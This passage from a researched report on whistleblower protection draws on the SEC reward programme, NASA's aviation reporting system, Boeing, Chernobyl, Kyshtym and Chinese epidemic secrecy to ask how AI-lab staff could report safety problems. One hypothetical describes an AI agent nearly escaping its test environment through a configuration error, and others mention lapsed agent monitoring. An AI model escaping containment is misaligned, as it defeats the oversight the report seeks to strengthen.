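This helps employees a great deal, because a manager can always deny bearing a grudge. But in February 2025, 13 years after UBS fired Murray, the appeals court threw out the verdict again over a few words in the judge's instructions to the jury and ordered a new trial.

### Dodd-Frank and the reward programme

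The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards. If a person voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay her between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. She doesn't have to be an employee, and she can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her.

Dodd-Frank also bans retaliation, with better remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee can go straight to federal court, has at least three years to do so and can recover double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had reported suspected violations to senior management at a property company, which fired him before he had told the SEC anything. He had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he could not seek a remedy under either law.

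The decision followed the statute's definition of a whistleblower closely, but it gives an employee who lets her employer try to fix the problem weaker protection than one who goes straight to the government. The SEC partly offsets the incentive to skip internal reporting by allowing larger awards to people who report internally as well, though a careful lawyer would still probably tell an employee to write to the SEC first.

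The SEC itself rarely punishes retaliation. According to GAO, by November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases against people and companies for impeding reports, which OpenAI's critics had complained of, but only five for retaliation. It also can't reinstate whistleblowers who were fired.

The programme receives a very large number of tips, but the totals are misleading. The SEC received 12,322 tips in 2022, and Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024) attributes the apparent growth after that to two people who sent thousands each year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that they were still doing so. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) has the latest totals.

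| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the two people | Other tips | Awards | People paid | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | About $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | Over $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

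Excluding the two enthusiasts, tips fell slightly until 2024 and then rose by more than a third in a single year. This could mean that more people knew about the programme, that there was more fraud to report, or that tips had become easier to write. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, November 2026) reported that whistleblowers' lawyers were attributing a surge of tips to AI. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

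The last column matters to anyone designing a reporting channel for AI staff, because encouraging people to report does not make a regulator act on what they say. The SEC took less than half as many enforcement actions in 2026 as in 2023, while tips rose.

Awards are also rare. The SEC paid awards to 48 people in 2025 and received about 15,000 tips that year, not counting those from two people. The comparison is rough because awards usually come years after the tip, but an employee who reports in the hope of an award has only a small chance of getting one.

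Even the programme's effect on enforcement is hard to isolate, because the SEC doesn't disclose which cases began with a whistleblower. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, analysed about 3,150 SEC cases from 2011 to 2025. Cases involving poor corporate records accounted for about 60% of the penalties, and insider trading for about 1%. They suspect the programme steers the SEC towards offences that leave a paper trail inside one company. They accept their data can't confirm this, because those offences may be more common or easier to punish heavily.

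A similar bias could arise in AI. An employee can report that her company skipped a test, but she can't see that five companies all rely on the same faulty test.

### Whether rewards attract bad reports

Critics of whistleblower rewards worry that the money encourages people to make weak accusations and to bypass the company. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found some support for both concerns in lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the government, and only 30% of the cases settled. But whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of those who bypassed the company may therefore have been right not to trust it. The accusation in a case that didn't settle may also have been true, but with too little evidence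 to prove it in court.

Rewards could also deter fraud without producing more reports. *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, in Chicago Booth Review, describes research by Heemin Lee on state laws that let private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Lee estimated that exposure to these laws cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. If so, a successful law might leave whistleblowers with less to report, and a regulator that judged the law by the number of tips would think it was failing.

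These rewards would be difficult to copy for AI safety because they are a share of a penalty. Even 30% of the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $300,000, less than an engineer at Anthropic typically earns in a year. A danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty, so the person who reported it would get nothing. A legislature could instead pay fixed awards from public funds, but an official would then have to decide what a warning was worth when the disaster had not happened.

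### Unemployment benefits and the cost of speaking

Comparing companies before and after a whistleblower law is unreliable because legislators usually pass such laws after a scandal, when people are paying more attention. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) instead used large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but have nothing to do with whistleblowing. If fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet, they should complain more when benefits rise.

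Workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. According to one abstract of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by an estimated 36.9%.

The increases in complaints and violations were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This fits the explanation that workers had become less afraid. Workplaces might also have become more dangerous, for example if benefits rose in states where employers were cutting corners, but a general decline in safety would probably have shown up at well-run companies too. The researchers say they also ruled out an increase in misconduct caused by the benefits.

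The 36.9% estimate is much less certain than the direction of the effect. No state has ever removed the whole cost of dismissal, so the researchers extrapolated from changes in benefits. The estimate also describes workers who could file a complaint about a hazard that an inspector could see in person.

Unemployment benefits are trivial for an AI researcher. California pays at most $450 a week, usually for 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. She may lose a hundred times that in unvested shares. The study supports the general claim that people report more when retaliation costs them less. For her, reducing that cost would mean protecting her shares, but the study doesn't show how many more AI researchers would speak up if a law did this.

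Money and job security may not be enough to get employees to report misconduct, because they don't address two other obstacles. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point out that employees often don't know that a regulator's programme exists, or doubt that the regulator will investigate.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather. The controller cleared it for the approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, while the controller expected them to stay safely above the terrain on the way. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

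About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it through a safety programme United had set up that year. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA's.

United's internal channel had worked as intended. The pilots reported the hazard, nobody punished them, and the company acted on their report. The channel failed to prevent the crash because the report never left United, although the hazard threatened every airline. Laws such as SB 53 that require an anonymous internal channel would not, by themselves, get such reports to other companies.

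The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised pilots limited immunity. But pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew a great deal about aviation and had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

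### How the reporting system works

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of what went wrong, with her name and contact details. NASA's analysts read it and may call her with questions. They then return the part of the form that identifies her, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. They also remove details such as the airline's name before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

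The reporter gets two kinds of protection from the FAA. First, the FAA may not use the report itself to punish her. Second, if it learns of the violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or licence suspension as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
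- she can prove that she sent NASA the report within ten days

The stamped slip proves that she filed a report. The FAA can still record that she broke the rule. Confidentiality does not cover reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA gives up some penalties that probably would not have deterred many honest mistakes, and in return it receives information it could hardly have obtained otherwise. The ten-day limit also gives pilots who think they may be in trouble a strong reason to report quickly.

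NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year through the system and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Those numbers don't measure how safe flying is. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns against treating its counts as rates. If reports of planes straying from their assigned altitude doubled, pilots might be making more mistakes, or they might have heard that a report could save their licence. NASA doesn't verify most of what people send, and once it has returned the slip, it can't ask the reporter more questions.

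No one can say how many crashes the system has prevented, either. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but the FAA made other changes at the same time. After the TWA crash, for example, it required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

The system also protects people only from the FAA, so an airline that recognised one of its mechanics in a published report could still punish her. She would need a whistleblower law to challenge the punishment. Congress passed such a law for airline workers in 2000 and extended it to aircraft manufacturers' staff in 2020.

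### The reports about Boeing in 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. By about the middle of the year, the FAA had received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, according to figures it gave reporters. It had received 11 in all of 2023.

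The law protecting Boeing's staff did not change between those two years, so new protection can't explain the rise. The most likely explanation is the attention that followed the blowout, when the FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and encouraged workers to come forward. Employees then had much better reason to think someone would act on what they said. Boeing said reports through its internal channel had also risen, by more than 500%, so employees were not just taking to the FAA what they would otherwise have told the company.

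The 126 reports don't show that Boeing's factories got worse in 2024, and many probably described problems workers had known about for years. They also don't show how many were accurate, and several people may have reported the same defect.

The rise suggests that the 11 reports in 2023 were a poor guide to how much Boeing's workers knew. California's Attorney General will soon begin publishing the number of reports from AI staff, and a low figure could be just as misleading.

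Protection for those workers was also slow. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a retaliation complaint in January 2017 under the same procedure that the federal AI bill would use. The complaint was still pending when he died in March 2024.

### What AI developers could copy

The case for a shared reporting system in AI is much the same as it was in aviation. Developers run similar tests on similar models, so a mistake at one company is likely to happen at another. Suppose an engineer discovers that an agent nearly escaped a test environment because of a common configuration error, and her company fixes the error and tells nobody. If she could report it to a neutral body, that body could warn other developers without naming her company.

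Removing names would protect her much less than it protects a pilot. The United States has more than 800,000 licensed pilots, and thousands of them may fly the same type of plane. Only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps six people at one of them saw the agent's logs. Her colleagues would recognise the incident from a description of the error, and researchers at rival companies might guess which developer was involved. The recipient could hold reports for several months and publish similar ones together, but the delay would make the warning less useful.

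A report about an AI developer would also be harder to check than one about an airline. Radar records when a plane strays from its altitude, investigators can read the flight recorders after a crash, and federal inspectors can examine an airline's maintenance logs. AI developers own the corresponding records, and no American inspection agency has a general right to see them. METR could read logs from the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI agreed.

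The FAA's waiver has no obvious equivalent for AI engineers. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it has the power to take away their licences. AI engineers have no licence, and the penalties they fear come from their employer. A government could instead waive a company's penalty for an honest mistake that its staff reported promptly, which would give the company a reason to encourage reporting. The waiver would have to exclude deliberate conduct, as the FAA's does, or a developer could release a dangerous model and then escape the penalty by reporting itself.

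Most reports to NASA describe the reporter's own mistakes or near misses, and they rarely accuse the reporter's boss of putting profit before safety. A similar system would suit the engineer reporting a configuration error. It would help the OpenAI employees much less, because they had warned executives about poor monitoring and were told that the release could not wait. They needed someone who could overrule those executives, and NASA has never had that power over an airline.

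### What a stock listing would change

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies, so it already covers many people who work on AI in the United States, including those at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. It also covers US-based staff of subsidiaries such as Google DeepMind, but probably not staff in London, since courts have generally refused to apply its retaliation rule abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic are different because they grew as private companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and neither company appears to have completed a listing before then. The law's protection for staff should begin when the SEC declares a company's registration effective, because the company then has to file regular reports. An announcement or a draft filing probably isn't enough.

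Some protection exists before that. Dodd-Frank protects employees of private companies from retaliation if they report securities fraud to the SEC. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), which is unrelated to the California paint case, the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of private contractors that work for public companies. An OpenAI engineer might try to rely on this ruling because OpenAI supplies Microsoft, but lower courts have since read it narrowly.

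A stock market listing would mainly add protection for internal reports. Suppose a newly listed developer tells investors that it monitors all its agents during testing, but an engineer knows the monitoring was off for three weeks. If she reasonably believes the statement defrauds shareholders or breaks SEC rules, she can tell her manager and have a federal claim if the company fires her for it. Before the listing, federal securities law would have protected her only if she had told the SEC. A listed company must also let employees complain anonymously to the board's audit committee, though only about accounting and auditing.

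The whistleblower would still have to connect the danger to something the company told investors or should have told them. Companies selling shares have to describe the main risks of their business, and their lawyers usually do so at length. If the prospectus disclosed that the company's monitoring sometimes fails, she might have no fraud to report.

A listing would also stop the company from punishing a former employee by excluding her from tender offers, though she would usually have to wait about six months after the initial public offering to sell her shares. Until she sold, her shares could lose value within minutes of her speaking out.

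## Soviet and Chinese secrecy before and after criticism was allowed

An engineer whose company punishes her for speaking can at least ask a court or a regulator for help, but a Soviet critic had no comparable recourse because the state that hid dangers also employed nearly everyone, owned the newspapers and controlled the courts. The Soviet constitution promised free speech, but citizens could not enforce that promise against the government as Americans can enforce the First Amendment. China's Communist Party has similar control over the press and the courts. Yet leaders in both countries sometimes let damaging information out, and researchers can now compare what the public learned with what officials already knew.

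### The explosion at Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried out and overheated. Most of the radioactive material fell close to the tank, but about a tenth drifted over a region where some 270,000 people lived and settled there. Over the next two years the authorities moved 10,000 to 12,000 of them, generally without telling them why. A local newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights. Mayak was in a closed city that appeared on no public map, so the accident was later named after a nearby town, Kyshtym.

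Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, gave the first detailed public account. The Soviet authorities had confined him to a psychiatric hospital in 1970 and taken away his citizenship in 1973 while he was abroad. He mentioned the explosion almost in passing in the British magazine *New Scientist* in November 1976, because he thought Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. A scientist who had emigrated to Israel then wrote that he had driven through the area in 1960 and seen signs telling drivers to keep their windows shut and not to stop.

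Medvedev found better evidence in Soviet scientific journals. Biologists had published many papers on how strontium-90 and caesium-137 moved through lakes, soil and animals, but censors had made them leave out where the contamination came from. Some of the lakes were far too large for anyone to have contaminated them as an experiment. Medvedev inferred from the species and dates in the papers that the contamination had occurred in the Urals in the late 1950s. He published this reconstruction as a book in 1979, and American scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reached a similar conclusion from the same kind of evidence.

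Medvedev could speak freely because he had left the Soviet Union, but his account mainly informed foreigners. People near Mayak could not buy his book, and the Soviet government did not admit the accident until June 1989, almost 32 years after it happened.

The CIA, like the Soviet government, kept quiet about an accident in the Urals. It had received reports of the accident by about 1960 but released them only in 1977, in response to a freedom of information request. Critics suspected that it had wanted to protect the American nuclear industry from bad publicity, though it may simply have been protecting its sources.

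### What the Chernobyl operators did not know

Soviet authorities hid the Kyshtym nuclear accident from the people living nearby. They also failed to tell operators of the same type of reactor elsewhere about a 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant.

That type was the RBMK, which used boiling water to cool its core. Under some conditions, more steam in the core made the nuclear reaction speed up, which produced still more steam. Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorbed neutrons. In November 1975 a power surge in one part of Leningrad's first reactor damaged its fuel, which showed that operators could lose control of a local surge.

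The authorities responded by adding limits to the operating rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Staff now needed the chief engineer's permission to run a reactor with the equivalent of fewer than 26 control rods in the core, and had to shut it down if the number fell below 15. But staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limits were meant to keep power evenly spread across the core. They did not know that with too few rods the reactor could become unstable and its emergency shutdown could fail.

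Operators who don't know the reason for a rule are more likely to treat it as a formality. Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran at or below the 15-rod minimum for more than six hours on 25 April 1986. Shortly before the explosion the next morning, it had the equivalent of eight rods. The rule was also hard to follow because the computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

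Engineers had found another defect in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. Each control rod had graphite attached below it. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. Pressing the emergency stop could therefore increase the power before reducing it. An engineer at Chernobyl pressed the emergency stop at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. A Soviet commission concluded in 1991 that this had set off the accident because nearly all the rods were raised.

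IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes the commission's findings as an annex. It concludes that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident because the organisations operating the plants did not exchange enough information. It blames poor communication and does not say that anyone deliberately withheld the facts, but the two are hard to separate in practice. One ministry ran Chernobyl, and another was in charge of the reactors' design. The second ministry also ran the nuclear weapons complex, including Mayak, and was used to treating its failures as secrets.

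Chernobyl's operators, like the TWA crew in 1974, needed a technical warning from people who had already encountered the same hazard. A confidential bulletin explaining the Leningrad accident would have been enough, and the government could have sent one without telling the public.

But a warning doesn't ensure that anyone will act. The reactor's chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the defect found at Ignalina and promised to correct it. He didn't change the design, and the restrictions he proposed never entered the operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never arise.

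### How the operators came to take the blame

V. P. Volkov, who led a group studying the safety of RBMK reactors at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, was the first expert to blame the Chernobyl reactor's design for the accident. On 1 May 1986, less than a week after the explosion, he wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. On 9 May he sent the same explanation to the country's leaders. A group of experts from the Ministry of Power reached a similar view by the end of the month.

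Aleksandrov then chaired two meetings in June at which, according to the 1991 commission, "all the causes of the accident were reduced exclusively to personnel errors." His institute had provided the scientific direction for the reactor, so he was helping to judge his own work.

In August, Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov presented the official account to the IAEA in Vienna. They admitted that the reactor had design flaws, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But they did not mention the defect in the rods, and an IAEA safety analyst told the newspaper that the accident "certainly was human error". The IAEA's experts based their first report on Legasov's account, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in labour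 camps.

Foreign scientists found the defect by calculation, much as Medvedev had found Kyshtym. Some could not reproduce the published power surge from the official explanation, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. The IAEA's advisers revised their report in 1992 and put more emphasis on the reactor's design, though they still thought the operators had made some serious errors of judgment. They wrote that their first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had told them about the rods.

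Volkov's letters show how little an internal warning can achieve when the people responsible for the problem control the official explanation. He was well qualified, he wrote to the right people, and later studies largely supported him, but the Soviet public did not get an official report agreeing with him for about five years.

### The Moscow Helsinki Group

Some Soviet citizens tried to hold the state to promises it had made to other governments. In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and 32 other European states signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted it because it recognised Europe's post-war borders. In return they accepted passages on human rights, family reunification and the flow of information. The Act was a political commitment, not a binding treaty, and created no court. But Soviet newspapers printed the full text, so anyone could quote it.

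The physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group on 12 May 1976. They presented it as a group that would help the government implement the Helsinki Final Act. Members collected complaints from across the country, checked what they could, and wrote numbered reports for the states that had signed the Act. They also gave copies to Western journalists. Foreign radio stations broadcast the contents back into the Soviet Union, where the state-owned press would not have printed them.

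The group produced 195 of these reports in six years. Their subjects included conditions in labour camps, the treatment of Crimean Tatars whom Stalin had deported, the harassment of religious families, and the refusal of permission to emigrate. A related commission investigated psychiatric hospitals that held political critics. Its members interviewed people who feared confinement, had psychiatrists examine them, and published the results. Such evidence gave foreign psychiatrists grounds to press for the Soviet psychiatric society's expulsion from their world association. The society resigned in 1983, before the association could vote.

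The authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977. Soviet law made it a crime to spread "anti-Soviet" material or to slander the Soviet system, and the court refused to hear the witnesses who Orlov said could confirm his reports. It sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Anatoly Shcharansky, another founder, received 13 years after the prosecution accused him of spying for the United States. Lyudmila Alexeyeva emigrated and represented the group abroad. Anatoly Marchenko died in prison in December 1986 after a long hunger strike. By 1981 the authorities had also imprisoned every member of a sister group in Ukraine.

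By September 1982, only three members were still free in Moscow, and prosecutors were threatening to put one of them, a lawyer in her seventies, on trial. The three announced that the group was ending its work.

The Helsinki Final Act gave the group an agreed standard and an audience of foreign governments, but it did not protect its members from arrest. Western delegates raised the imprisoned members' cases at the follow-up conferences, which made holding them more damaging to Soviet diplomacy. The government released Shcharansky in a prisoner exchange in February 1986 and Orlov later that year in a deal that also freed an American journalist, but both had to leave the country.

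### What came out under glasnost

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon called for *glasnost*, or openness. He wanted newspapers and citizens to expose lazy and corrupt officials who were obstructing his economic reforms. He wasn't proposing to let anyone challenge the Communist Party's right to rule.

The Soviet authorities were still secretive when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. They waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the plant. They announced the accident on 28 April, in a few sentences on the evening news, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. On 1 May crowds marched through Kyiv for the annual parade, although radiation levels there had risen. Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

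Disclosure then widened over several years. The Soviet government resumed publishing infant mortality figures, which it had stopped publishing in the 1970s when infant mortality was rising. It stopped jamming the BBC's Russian service in 1987 and the American-funded Radio Liberty in 1988. In the summer of 1988 it cancelled the history examinations for school-leavers because the textbooks no longer matched what newspapers were printing about Stalin.

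Newspapers published detailed maps of Chernobyl's fallout in early 1989, nearly three years after the accident. The maps showed heavy contamination in parts of Belarus more than 200 kilometres from the plant, far outside the evacuated zone. Families there had spent those years eating local milk and vegetables. Officials had known about many of the affected places since 1986 and had brought clean food to some of them, but without the maps, residents could not compare contamination in their village with that in neighbouring ones or judge whether to move.

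The government acknowledged Kyshtym a few months after the maps. In December 1989 the new Soviet parliament condemned the secret agreement by which Stalin and Hitler had divided eastern Europe. In April 1990 the government admitted that Stalin's secret police had shot thousands of Polish prisoners at Katyn.

The Soviet parliament passed the law on the press last, in June 1990, and it took effect on 1 August. It banned censorship and let private citizens found newspapers, although printing state secrets remained illegal. The state and the Party still owned most of the paper and printing presses that new newspapers needed.

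### Law, the accident and weakening control

The press law can't have caused the main disclosures, because nearly all of them came before it. Even the commission that reopened the Chernobyl investigation came earlier, in February 1990. A legal change in April 1989 probably mattered more to individual critics. The government replaced the crime of anti-Soviet agitation, which courts had used against Orlov, with a narrower ban on calling for the overthrow of the state. But prosecutors had mostly stopped bringing such cases by then, and Gorbachev had freed many political prisoners in 1987.

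The press law was more useful in preventing a return to secrecy. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania, and newspapers reported it. Gorbachev suggested suspending the law but met strong objections in parliament and did not do so. When hardliners attempted a coup that August, they banned most of the independent newspapers, and several of the banned papers published a joint one. The law did not stop the plotters, but a year of legal publication had produced editors willing to defy them.

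Chernobyl clearly pushed the government towards openness, but the dates suggest a smaller effect than Gorbachev later described. Twenty years after the accident, he wrote that it was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse and called it a turning point for free expression. He had reasons to say so, since it made the collapse look less like a result of his own policies. He had called for glasnost before the accident, and the contamination maps appeared almost three years after it. If the shock of the accident had been enough, the government would have published them in 1986, when residents could have used them to avoid far more radiation.

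The Soviet government hid the Kyshtym accident for decades but admitted the Chernobyl accident within three days, partly because Swedish instruments had detected it. The comparison is imperfect because Gorbachev was a different kind of leader from Nikita Khrushchev, who ruled in 1957. But in both cases the government told its citizens much less than it knew, and the details that foreigners could not measure stayed secret longest.

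The timing of the maps fits a third explanation, the weakening of central control. In March 1989 the Soviet Union held its first national elections with real competition for many seats. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a reporter in the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr, had found that the authorities were building new homes for evacuees on contaminated land. Her newspaper refused to print the story. She stood for the new parliament, won by a wide margin, and raised the matter in Moscow. Popular movements in Ukraine and Belarus took up the issue, and local officials who wanted money from Moscow for resettlement now had a reason to publicise the contamination they had once helped to hide.

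These causes cannot be weighed exactly because each strengthened the others. Gorbachev's tolerance let people organise, which made it harder for him to withdraw that tolerance. The protection did not last everywhere. Alexeyeva and others revived the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1989, but a Moscow court ordered it to dissolve in January 2023. The official ground was that the group was registered in the Moscow region but had worked outside it.

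### Jiang Yanyong and the SARS figures

Chinese officials made an unusually sharp correction to their figures for SARS, a dangerous form of pneumonia, after a doctor wrote a letter. The disease had been spreading in southern China since late 2002. On 3 April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had had only 12 cases and three deaths, and that it was safe to visit.

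Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon who had retired from a senior post at a military hospital in Beijing, saw the broadcast. Colleagues had told him that one military hospital in the city was treating about 60 patients and that at least six had died. The next day he wrote to two television stations under his own name. Neither broadcast his letter, but it reached the American magazine *Time*, which published his account on 8 April.

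The World Health Organization (WHO) then pressed for access to Beijing's military hospitals, which had not been reporting their patients to the city's health authorities. Its inspectors visited them on 15 April and said publicly that the city probably had 100 to 200 cases. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339 and announced more than 400 suspected cases. It dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing.

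Jiang deserves only part of the credit for this. The WHO had already advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong, foreign businesses were worried, and China's new leaders had an interest in blaming officials whom their predecessors had appointed. But Jiang named specific hospitals, so inspectors could check his claim. Without it, they might not have known to ask about the military patients.

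Chinese newspapers praised him for a while. In February 2004 he wrote another letter, asking the leadership to reconsider its verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, whose wounded he had treated. That June the authorities detained him for about seven weeks. Both letters were signed and based on what he had seen in hospital, but the first had helped the leaders control an epidemic, while the second questioned the Party's right to have used force.

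After SARS, the Chinese government built a national computer system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to central authorities. A draft law on emergencies would have fined news organisations for reporting on them without permission, but legislators removed that clause before passing the law in 2007. They kept a ban on spreading false information about emergencies, and officials still decided what was false.

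### Li Wenliang's reprimand

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private online group of former classmates that seven people from a local seafood market had SARS. He asked them to warn their families but not to pass the message on. He soon added that the virus was a coronavirus and that laboratories were still identifying the exact type. Screenshots of the messages spread quickly.

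Li was passing on a laboratory report that had reached him indirectly from Ai Fen, the head of the hospital's emergency department. The hospital's disciplinary office reprimanded her. On 1 January Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and state television repeated the announcement nationwide. On 3 January police made Li sign a letter stating that his comments were untrue and had seriously disturbed public order.

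Li's one factual mistake was calling the disease SARS when it was COVID-19. His warning was sound, because the two viruses are closely related and both spread between people. The government did not confirm that the new virus spread this way until 20 January, 17 days after Li signed the reprimand. By then he had caught it from a patient. He published the reprimand online at the end of January and died on 7 February.

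Public anger was immediate, and the central government sent investigators to Wuhan the same day. On 19 March they reported that the police had been wrong to reprimand Li and had not followed proper procedure. The police withdrew the reprimand, apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers. In April the government named Li a martyr, one of its highest honours.

The withdrawal cleared Li's name but gave no one else a right to speak. Earlier that March a Chinese magazine had published an interview with Ai, and censors quickly removed it. Readers kept it in circulation by rewriting it in emoji and Morse code. In December 2020 a court in Shanghai sentenced Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who had posted videos from Wuhan during the lockdown, to four years in prison.

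| | Jiang Yanyong, 2003 | Li Wenliang, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Retired senior military surgeon | Practising eye doctor |
| What he said | The minister's figures were false | Colleagues should protect themselves |
| Whom he told | Television stations, then a foreign magazine | A private group of doctors |
| First official response | None in public | A police reprimand within four days |
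| Official correction | 12 days after publication | Reprimand withdrawn after 11 weeks |
| Senior officials dismissed | Health minister and mayor of Beijing | None over the reprimand |

Jiang was much more defiant than Li, but at first he suffered less. His rank and age probably gave him some protection, and foreign press coverage made it awkward to punish him. He also wrote when the epidemic was months old and the WHO was already asking questions. Li spoke at the start, when local officials could still hope the problem would disappear.

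The computer system built after SARS should have made Li's message unnecessary. But The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's health officials had wanted to approve cases before hospitals entered them, and that the national disease-control centre learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online. Wuhan's police were punishing people for this kind of leak.

### Automated air monitors

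China's central government has also obtained more accurate information by taking measurement away from local officials. For years, cities reported their own air quality to Beijing. Local leaders' careers depended partly on meeting targets, so they had a reason to report clean air. In 2013 the government began a campaign against pollution and replaced the cities' reporting with automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing.

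*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the change in monitors to estimate how much the cities had been hiding. A "principal-agent problem" arises when someone relies on a subordinate whose interests differ from her own. Cities began using the new monitors on different days. The actual amount of dust in the air should not jump on the day a city changes its equipment, so a sudden jump in the reported amount must come from the change in reporting. The paper made this before-and-after comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, 654 times.

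Reported levels of PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, a city with 135 micrograms per cubic metre would previously have reported 100, about a quarter too low.

Some of the 35% gap may not be due to cheating, because the old and new instruments might have given different readings even if everyone had been honest. But that difference should be roughly the same everywhere. In an earlier version of their paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Officials in dirty cities had more to hide, so this pattern suggests that much of the gap was deliberate.

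The false figures had affected what people did. After automation, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters. They could see and smell bad air, but apparently they had underestimated how much protection they needed. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) presents the study as an example of how technology can help a central government check on the administrators it relies on for reporting.

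Automated monitoring works only where the government knows in advance what to measure. It could put a dust monitor in every city, but no instrument in Wuhan was set up to detect an unknown virus. Officials can also tamper with the monitors. In 2017 a court jailed several environmental officials from Xi'an for stuffing cotton gauze into air monitors to filter the incoming air.

The central government could get these readings without freer newspapers. It chose to publish them partly because the American embassy in Beijing had been posting its own hourly readings online since 2008, and residents had noticed that the embassy's readings showed worse pollution than the official ones.

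### A model of tolerated criticism

In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin proposed a reason why an authoritarian ruler might permit criticism. A ruler depends on officials he can't watch himself. If newspapers can report that a governor is incompetent, the ruler can replace him, and other governors will work harder. But citizens who read the same newspapers may conclude that the ruler is also at fault, and they learn that their neighbours know it too, which makes a revolt easier to organise.

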